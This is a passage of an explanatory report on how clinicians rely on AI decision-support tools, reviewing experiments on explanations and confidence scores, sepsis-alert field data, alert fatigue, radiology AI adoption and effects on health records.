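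The same problem could arise with a sepsis score. A predicted risk of 30% might be based on many similar patients in the training data, three in ten of whom had sepsis, or the model might have had almost no similar patients to learn from. Clinicians can't tell which from the percentage alone. This is a good argument for showing more information, but it assumes that busy clinicians will notice it and draw the right conclusion.

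### Explanations of images

The largest of the clinical experiments tested that assumption with a model that made systematic errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

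Two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
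| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model, explained | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, explained | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

(The accuracies with AI are calculations from the baseline and the changes.)

Clinicians with explanations did slightly better with both models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are small. With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points that clinicians had lost. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations might have made the loss slightly worse or undone more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but a safer conclusion is that explanations did not fully remove it.

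The errors should have been fairly easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from an explanation, a clinician had to look at it, recognise that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and give the prediction less weight. The explanations restored less than half of the lost accuracy, so clinicians must often have missed at least one of these steps.

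Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and on some of the X-rays they marked where the condition was visible. The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by about 6%. Radiologists improved by about 3%, which could be due to chance. But all of the advice was correct, so the marks may have helped only by making physicians more willing to agree, like explanation A above.

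The team's earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, included wrong advice but no explanations. (The newsletter quoted in the last section appears to describe this experiment. Its 27% and 41% are the shares of radiologists and of other physicians who gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, not rates of incorrect diagnosis.) Neither experiment shows what happens when a mark on the X-ray accompanies wrong advice. The mark could lead the physician to look closely and find nothing there, or it could make her mistake a harmless shadow for a lesion.

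Other imaging results are similarly modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and the surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so practice could account for some of the gains. The review classed only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

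*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) seems to show a much larger benefit. Participants detected about 60% of strep infections with an AI system that gave supporting information, compared with 10% with an existing clinical prediction rule. But the participants with AI also had the system's diagnosis, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the explanations. Some of the 121 participants saw how well the model performed in general, some saw how much each feature had contributed, and some saw example cases. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups, which suggests that the kind of information mattered little.

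### Explanations of treatment advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) came closer to the test described above in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five expert psychopharmacologists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

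Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. Eight of the 12 recommendations were correct and four incorrect. Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as the output of a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of a single model's track record. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a list of four features from the patient's history, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients with insomnia. Others came with a placebo, a statement that the recommendations used the patients' diagnostic codes, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation had an effect.

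| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues stress that clinicians scored significantly lower when they received wrong advice with a feature list, but this comparison combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the list. Compared with the same wrong advice without an explanation, the feature list lowered the score by only 0.036, and the 95% intervals of the two scores overlap heavily. The prescribing rules raised the score for wrong advice by about the same amount. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that any of the explanations improved reliance, and its evidence that feature lists made reliance worse is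 weaker than the comparison with the baseline suggests.

Wrong advice hurt the clinicians' scores, but they also rejected many good recommendations. They would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the recommended drug. With recommendations they scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them. An explanation that led them to accept more of the good recommendations would have been very useful, but none noticeably did.

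Researchers often can't say which dose is right in intensive care, which limits what an experiment on explanations can show. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluids and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Seeing the AI's recommended dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doctors who had no advice on the same patients. The shift was 85 ml an hour when doctors also saw which features had mattered most. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation.

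The feature lists therefore added no measurable influence, but they could still have improved reliance. If an explanation led doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less, the average shift could stay the same. Nagendran and colleagues couldn't check this because there was no agreed right dose.

Some of the doctors commented that the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a difficulty for designing explanations. AI is attractive partly because it can find patterns that clinicians don't see, but an explanation that describes such a pattern may look wrong to a clinician because it is unfamiliar. A doctor who rejects advice whenever its explanation seems implausible will catch some of the model's errors but also lose some of its best advice.

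An explanation can also persuade people who barely examine it. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-clinical experiment in which explanations moved people further towards advice, and poor explanations did so as much as good ones.

More elaborate advice can lead to worse decisions than a simple recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions and one of three types of advice, which differed in how much freedom they left physicians to reason for themselves. Physicians given simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those given a less prescriptive type.

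The recommendations were often poor, and physicians who always followed them would have chosen the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. A measure that counts only whether clinicians followed the advice would miss cases where a recommendation led a physician to a better treatment than her first idea, even though she rejected it. It would still be rash to design tools to give bad advice on purpose, because these were all complex decisions and the physicians were presumably paying more attention than they would at the end of a night shift.

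### Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinical tools should display how accurate they have been on past cases similar to the current one. The evidence is a study of 272 people that compared five conditions. Showing the tool's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but showing its overall accuracy did not.

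*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in more detail. The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, each participant made 40 judgements for a possible bonus and learned after every one whether it was correct.

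One group of participants worked without the model's help. The other four saw the answer of a model that was right 80% of the time. One of those four saw only the answer. Each of the other three also saw one more figure, which was the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar people. To work out the accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to predict where the model would go wrong. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and participants saw how often the model had been right for the person's subgroup.

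People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. They scored 79.0% when they saw the model's answer and 79.6% when they were also told its overall accuracy. Confidence scores gave 82.5%, and the model's accuracy on similar cases gave 81.5%. Both results are slightly better than the 80% participants would have scored by always copying the model. Gurney and colleagues are therefore right that showing accuracy on similar cases helped and showing overall accuracy barely did. But ordinary confidence scores, which the title *Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests we should improve on, did at least as well as similar-case accuracy.

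The results are more informative when split by whether the model was right. The study deliberately gave four of the model's eight wrong answers a low confidence score and a low similar-case accuracy, and gave the other four misleadingly high ones. The table shows odds ratios for following the model, relative to people who saw only its answer. An odds ratio of 2 would mean following about 89% of answers instead of 80%.

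| Information shown | Model right | Model wrong, figures low | Model wrong, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

(These are conversions of the coefficients that Behzad and colleagues report. The "overall accuracy" group did not see the low and high figures.)

Stating the model's overall accuracy produced the same pattern as explanation A. People followed the model somewhat more whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong answers could be chance. When the case-by-case figures were informative, they led people to follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones that had low figures. When the model was wrong and the figure was high, people followed it more often than if they had seen no figure.

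This last result fits badly with Gurney and colleagues' claim that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, the figure did less harm than a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both made people more likely to accept the error.

Whether such a display would help on a ward depends mainly on how well the confidence scores separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a sepsis model made most of its mistakes with high confidence, showing the scores could do more harm than good. Clinicians would also have less practice at using the scores than these participants, who learned the right answer within seconds.

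Physicians may be able to use a good confidence score. In *Do as AI say*, they felt less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. A low score might have prompted them to act on that doubt.

### Reasons in prose

When a language model gives reasons for a diagnosis, the text combines features of an explanation and a confidence display. It can refer to the patient's actual symptoms, and its tone can suggest certainty or doubt. Neither is a dependable guide to whether the diagnosis is right, because the reasons are also model output and may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

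In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, 17 of 22 participants worried about errors that AI states confidently. A consultant surgeon said that a senior doctor can usually detect a junior's mistake, partly from "the uncertainty in their voice". The surgeon added that a junior doctor may not feel able to question AI when it gives a wrong answer with confidence.

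Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The two trials of language-model advice in the last section don't settle the question, because neither varied whether the advice came with reasons. To isolate the effect of the prose, researchers would need to give clinicians the same right and wrong diagnoses with and without written reasons. The surgeon's worries are reasonable, but they can't replace such a trial.

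### What explanations may still be good for

Explanations look more helpful in the research as a whole than in the experiments above. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these additions improved accuracy or made the tool easier to interpret. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased clinicians' mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Some studies must be in both groups. But a tool that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and a count of positive studies combines tools that were nearly always right with tools that were often wrong.

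Clinicians tend to like explanations. In a survey described in the 2026 imaging review, 97 clinicians rated one type of heat map highly for understandability and trust, and the Spanish professionals in the last section also ranked explainability high. This could matter where clinicians reject good tools. But clinicians' opinions of a tool may not predict how they use it. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful. Yet those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it.

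Explanations can also make advice contestable by giving clinicians something specific to object to. One of the wrong recommendations in that experiment was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom it is less suitable. If the accompanying feature list left out the heart disease, a psychiatrist could reasonably object that the model had missed something important. If she saw only the drug's name, she could still disagree, but she could say less about why the model was wrong.

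In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), staff who used tuberculosis software in Manila similarly said that the heat map helped them find abnormalities on X-rays, and that they examined a patient more thoroughly when they disagreed with the software. They also felt more confident when the software's score and heat map matched their own assessment. That confidence is less justified if they looked at the heat map first, because it may have influenced their assessment.

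Explanations are probably most useful for finding faults in a model before clinicians depend on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The link is real, since families call a priest when a patient is dying, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. Doctors might then act too slowly or treat patients unnecessarily.

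*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends checks of this kind across many patients, for example to see whether race or gender influences predictions disproportionately. It also warns that the same features may top the list in correct and incorrect predictions, which may be partly why feature lists help so little at the bedside. A doctor who sees one list can't tell from it whether the prediction is correct. A review team with several hundred lists and the patients' outcomes can compare the correct predictions with the incorrect ones, and can fix or reject the model before any doctor has to spot the fault alone.

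## How does reliance change over months of use in hospitals?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and no patient came to harm from a wrong answer. On a ward, a clinician may encounter the same tool hundreds of times. She is often busy when it interrupts her, she hears what her colleagues think of it, and she may have to explain a missed diagnosis to a family. Researchers can use hospital records to track how her reliance changes under those conditions, but few have done so for long. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI usually measured short-term performance on a task, not outcomes for patients or hospitals.

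Field data also have weaknesses. In an experiment, researchers can choose the tool's errors and know the right answers. In a hospital, nobody may ever establish the right answer, clinicians who dislike a tool can often avoid it, and the staff, patients and software all change over time.

### What an override rate measures

Overrides are the easiest thing to count in hospital records. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug safety alerts. High override rates don't necessarily mean that clinicians disagree with the alerts, since staff at Ochsner overrode alerts they agreed with. A doctor may, for example, agree that two drugs interact but prescribe both because the patient has taken them for years without trouble.

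Overrides can also be frequent because most alerts are false. On the invented ward in the first section, 95 of the 135 sepsis alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed exactly those 95 would override 70% of the alerts. If she overrode only 40%, she would follow at least 41 false alerts. A falling override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are using a tool less well.

*Learning from Disagreement* proposes training models on overrides instead of only counting them as failures. That makes sense if the clinician had a good reason, but researchers need a way to tell good overrides from careless ones. To do that, they need to know what was wrong with the patient as well as what the clinician clicked.

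### TREWS in five hospitals

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of a paper published in 2022, is one of the few field studies to report both. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University. The study followed the model's use in two academic and three community hospitals around Maryland and Washington, D.C., between April 2018 and March 2020. The hospitals switched it on at different times, so the follow-up lasted from 11 months to two years.

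TREWS calculates a patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. When the risk crosses a threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. A doctor or advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can open it to see the reasons for the alert and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. She doesn't have to respond, and no pop-up blocks her work. Staff at one hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* had previously used a rule-based sepsis alert that did pop up.

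The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. Henry and colleagues cite earlier systems in which clinicians responded to only 6% to 45% of alerts.

The other 62% may sound like a vote against the model. To see whether it was, we can compare the clinicians' answers with the sepsis criteria that the researchers later applied to the records:

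| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Met the sepsis criteria** | 5,388 (71%) | 2,215 (29%) |
| **Did not meet them** | 5,256 (25%) | 15,384 (75%) |

(Only the 5,388 and the 71% appear in the paper. The rest are calculations from its totals.)

About 87% of the dismissals were for patients who did not meet the criteria, so most look appropriate. About half of the confirmations were also for patients who did not meet the criteria, which could indicate over-reliance. But researchers don't agree on how to identify sepsis from records, and early treatment may have stopped some infections before they damaged an organ. Some of the dismissals in the top row may also have been right at the time, if the patient developed sepsis later.

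### Did prompt answers help patients?

Henry and colleagues examined antibiotic timing in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. When a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter than when nobody did. When a clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours, it was 1.85 hours shorter than for all other patients, including those whose alerts a clinician had dismissed. Both figures are adjusted for the patients' condition, the time of day and other factors.

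A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) examined patient outcomes, again comparing patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with the rest. Those with prompt confirmation had lower hospital mortality and less organ failure. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this work a trial, but it was a cohort study that did not randomly assign patients to prompt confirmation.

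Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly probably differed from the others from the start. Even if the alerts had no influence and clinicians merely recorded what they already thought, patients with confirmed alerts would still get antibiotics sooner. A doctor who suspected sepsis would confirm the alert and order antibiotics straight away, while a doctor who suspected heart failure would dismiss it and order them hours later, when the infection became obvious. The patients with confirmed alerts might also survive more often because their illness was easier to recognise. Henry and colleagues could adjust for the symptoms in the record, but not for what the doctor suspected before seeing the alert.

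The 1.12-hour figure is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts a prompt dismissal as a prompt answer. But doctors who answer alerts quickly may also be quick to order antibiotics. Henry, the university and one of the senior authors are entitled to revenue from licensing the system, which is another reason to want an independent evaluation.

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. The trial tested a different tool in one emergency department, so it can't confirm the size of the TREWS effect, but it makes it more plausible that a sepsis alert can speed up treatment.

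### Clinicians who had answered before

Clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days were 22% more likely to evaluate a new one within three hours. They were also about a third less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis who later needed a substantial course of antibiotics. Emergency department staff, who saw more alerts, showed similar differences.

The TREWS result doesn't establish that clinicians learned to trust the system by using it, though that is the obvious explanation. Some clinicians answer more alerts than others by temperament, so those who answered one last month would be more likely to answer one today even if their trust hadn't changed. The measure of experience also counted only alerts that a clinician had evaluated, so a doctor who had seen and ignored ten icons counted as having no recent experience. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues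 (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, do expect trust to keep changing as clinicians gain experience, which would make it hard to predict which patients get treatment because of an alert.

Even if experience made clinicians more willing to confirm alerts, it may not have made them better at judging which alerts were correct. Henry and colleagues analysed dismissals only among patients with sepsis, so a clinician who had begun to confirm every alert would do very well on that measure. The paper doesn't break down dismissals of false alerts by clinicians' experience.

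### Repeated alerts in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied a larger set of alerts from an earlier generation of rule-based software. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received almost 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

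Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians become less responsive to alerts because they receive too many. Ancker and colleagues tested two possible causes. Clinicians might be overloaded by the number of alerts and the effort of finding the useful ones, or become desensitised to the same alert over time.

The evidence favoured overload as the explanation for clinicians accepting fewer reminders. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw and the number of visits made no noticeable difference.

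The 30% figure could reflect limited time rather than weariness. Visits averaged about 3.2 reminders. A doctor who had time to act on one per visit would accept 31% of them, and if the number rose to 4.2 she would accept 24%, a relative fall of about a quarter with no change in her attitude or attention. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode later repeats 88% of the time, which could also be a sign of weariness, but we would expect the same if the patient had already refused the vaccine.

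To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder, showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

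### Telling fatigue from loss of trust

A clinician with alert fatigue stops responding because she can't keep up with the alerts, though she may still think the tool is accurate. A clinician who has lost trust would ignore the tool even on a quiet day. Both produce the same overrides, but sending fewer repeat alerts would help the first clinician, while the second needs a more accurate tool or better evidence that the current one is accurate.

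A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distinguished not relying on alerts from being fatigued by them: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Another described dismissing an alert because it appeared when she opened a chart for a different purpose. She dismissed it because of its timing, so the dismissal is weak evidence of whether she would have believed the alert an hour later.

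In the TREWS data, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a new alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. But once they evaluated it, they were no more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who had sepsis. This looks more like a shortage of time or attention than a loss of trust. On evening and night shifts, though, clinicians were about 20% more likely to dismiss true alerts, so being busy or tired may also affect their judgement.

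False alarms over a long period can probably cause both problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients on ordinary wards, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled deterioration, and some projects disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had experienced fatigue earlier. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to fatigue, workflow and the model's failures.

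### Five years of flagged blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the longest record of reliance on an imaging tool. The paper covers an AI system that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan up the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map.

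In the first year of using the AI tool, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12% or 13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% or 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that radiologists may have learned that the tool was accurate or begun to defer to it too much. Which explanation is right depends on how many flags were false. If about 12% were false, the later rejection rate is about right. If 30% were false, radiologists rejected about the right number at first and later accepted roughly 18 false clots in every 100 flags. To find out, an independent panel could read a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer.

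Follow-up scans are a poor way to check the first diagnosis, and fewer than 4% of patients had one. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the new scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who used AI for chest X-rays said they had come to know its typical errors and checked those findings more carefully. If the radiologists reading lung scans did the same, they could reject fewer flags and still catch most of the false ones. But radiologists who had developed automation bias might describe themselves the same way.

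The decline may also partly reflect changes in who was reading. The average radiologist appears in the data for less than two years, so the radiologists in year five were often different from those in year one. The later years also include only the sites that adopted the tool early. The developer improved the interface during the study, which could have changed behaviour without any change in trust.

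Radiologists still differed widely after five years. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Near the top of the range, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two and then rose to about 50%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and later became more independent.

That is possible, but chance could produce much of the spread because many radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting a flag, about 7% of those with seven flags would still reject three or more, a rate of at least 43%. Rates would vary even more among the half of radiologists who read fewer scans.

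Workload seems to have mattered less here than with TREWS. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. Years of experience made no clear difference either.

A better study would compare each reader with her own earlier behaviour. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a method that orders each reader's cases by time and estimates how the chance of accepting the AI's answer changes with each session, allowing for differences in how often readers agree with it at the start. The study was a computer-based feasibility test, so it isn't evidence of how radiologists change in practice.

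### Short follow-ups of other advisers

Other recent studies return to the same clinicians, but over shorter periods and mostly to ask for their opinions. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* followed 37 doctors who used AI to help diagnose cancer patients and plan treatment. After three months, 40% of them took no more than 30 minutes to reach a decision, and after six months 67.7% did. They may have become faster because they learned to use the software or because they checked its suggestions less closely, and decision times can't distinguish the two.

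Studies of language models have covered even shorter periods. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians used a language-model assistant for five days and rated each day how much time it saved and how well it supported their decisions. Neither rating changed significantly. Only 10 of the 28 participants completed all five days, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change, and a working week is probably too short for a clinician to learn much about rare errors.

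In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of language-model advice on diagnosis, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried the tool. This is a change in attitude after a trial session, and the share had little room to rise from 91%.

In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, the model's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it gave a second opinion after seeing them, and 3% when it gave its opinion first. Over months of use, a physician who always enters her own diagnosis before asking for advice may therefore see a lot of agreement that partly repeats what she typed. If she treats that agreement as evidence that the model is accurate, her trust could grow steadily even if its independent advice were poor. The trial did not test this, but it would be worth testing before hospitals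 interpret growing satisfaction as a sign of accuracy.

### How use can rise without trust

Surveys suggest that many clinicians use AI without considering it trustworthy. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Business Standard reported that 49% used an AI tool for work but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. At least 12% of respondents therefore used AI without calling it trustworthy.

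Trust ranged from 19% in the United States and 21% in the United Kingdom to 54% in Japan. Reported trust also depends on the question asked. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, but that figure includes 32.8% who trusted them only somewhat. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so their results don't show whether trust is rising.

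The gap between use and trust exists partly because much of the use is low-risk. Clinicians in the Elsevier survey mainly used general tools such as ChatGPT to search the literature, look up drugs, study and prepare material for patients. A doctor can check a drug dose against another source in a minute, so she can use the tool without trusting it much. But use is also spreading to decisions about patients. Among those who used AI at work, the share who frequently or always used specialised clinical tools rose from 22% to 34% in a year.

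Clinicians can also use a tool for confirmation. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who trusts the tool only when it agrees with her might consult it on every scan and never change a diagnosis because of it. She would use it often but hardly rely on it, although the reassurance might lead her to stop examining a scan sooner.

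Clinicians sometimes have little choice about using a tool. The tool that detects lung clots rearranged the queue whether or not a radiologist wanted it to. Managers can also encourage use, and in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the Kenyan clinic group Penda Health did so with personal coaching and comparisons between colleagues. Some clinicians may follow a tool to protect themselves, since a missed diagnosis is harder to defend if the software flagged it.

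Lack of time can have the same effect. Nearly two in five clinicians in the Elsevier survey said exhaustion had impaired their ability to treat patients, and only 32% said their institution provided good AI training. A tired doctor who doubts a tool's answer may accept it anyway because she doesn't have ten minutes to check it.

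## How does reliance change the inputs and labels?

When a doctor accepts a tool's answer without checking it, her decision goes into the patient's record. The tool may have led her to order a blood test, order it at a different time, write a longer note or enter a diagnosis she would not have made alone. Researchers have directly measured changes in clinicians' notes. They have less evidence on extra tests and copied diagnoses, and we can only infer what happens to the data if clinicians start waiting for an alert before they test.

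### What records leave out

A record contains only what somebody chose to measure and write down. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* compared test results with recorded diagnoses at an academic health system between 2012 and 2019. For example, it counted patients as having high blood pressure if two outpatient readings at least 30 days apart were 140/90 or above. The diagnosis was missing from the records of 39.8% of these patients, compared with 21.6% of patients with high cholesterol and 5.2% of those with diabetes.

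A model trained on the recorded diagnoses would treat all of those patients as free of the condition. A tool that only reminded doctors to enter the diagnosis could raise the number of these patients recorded as having high blood pressure by about two-thirds, without anyone's blood pressure changing.

Sicker patients also have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in a high-severity class had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients. The number of results is therefore a sign of how ill a patient is, even before anyone reads them.

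The time of a test is informative too. Hospitals usually take blood early in the morning so the results are ready for the ward round, and a test at another hour often means a clinician is worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, cites evidence that the time of day a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes how test timing can mislead researchers, citing later work which found that at least part of an apparent body-clock rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

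A prediction model can learn from doctors' test-ordering habits even if its developers never intended it to. If blood tests at 3 a.m. tend to precede bad outcomes, the model can use the time of a test as a sign that the night doctor suspected a problem. This works only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

### Tests that follow an alert

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool added to a patient's record. At a Penda Health clinic in Nairobi, a clinical officer (a non-physician who diagnoses and prescribes) thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

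Without the prompt, the boy's record would probably have shown a cold and no heart findings. The prompt improved both his care and the record. But if clinicians come to rely on such prompts to decide when to listen to a child's heart, they may stop checking when no prompt appears.

Suppose ten of 1,000 children have a heart defect and the tool flags six of the ten. If clinicians examine every child properly, the records will include the four defects the tool missed. If they examine only the flagged children, they will find only the other six, and the tool will seem to have missed none. This second effect is an inference, while the boy's extra examination was observed, though it is a single case chosen for a news story.

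### Counting predictions made after a doctor has acted

The timing of tests matters especially for the Epic sepsis model. Its inputs include laboratory results, and some of those results exist only because a doctor already suspects an infection. If the score rises after she has ordered the tests, the model may rank the patient correctly without giving her any new information.

A hypothetical sepsis model gives every patient either a high or a low score. Before anyone acts on the scores, it gives a high score to 50% of the patients who will develop sepsis and 30% of the others. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the sensitivity (50%) and the share of unaffected patients with a low score (70%), or 0.60.

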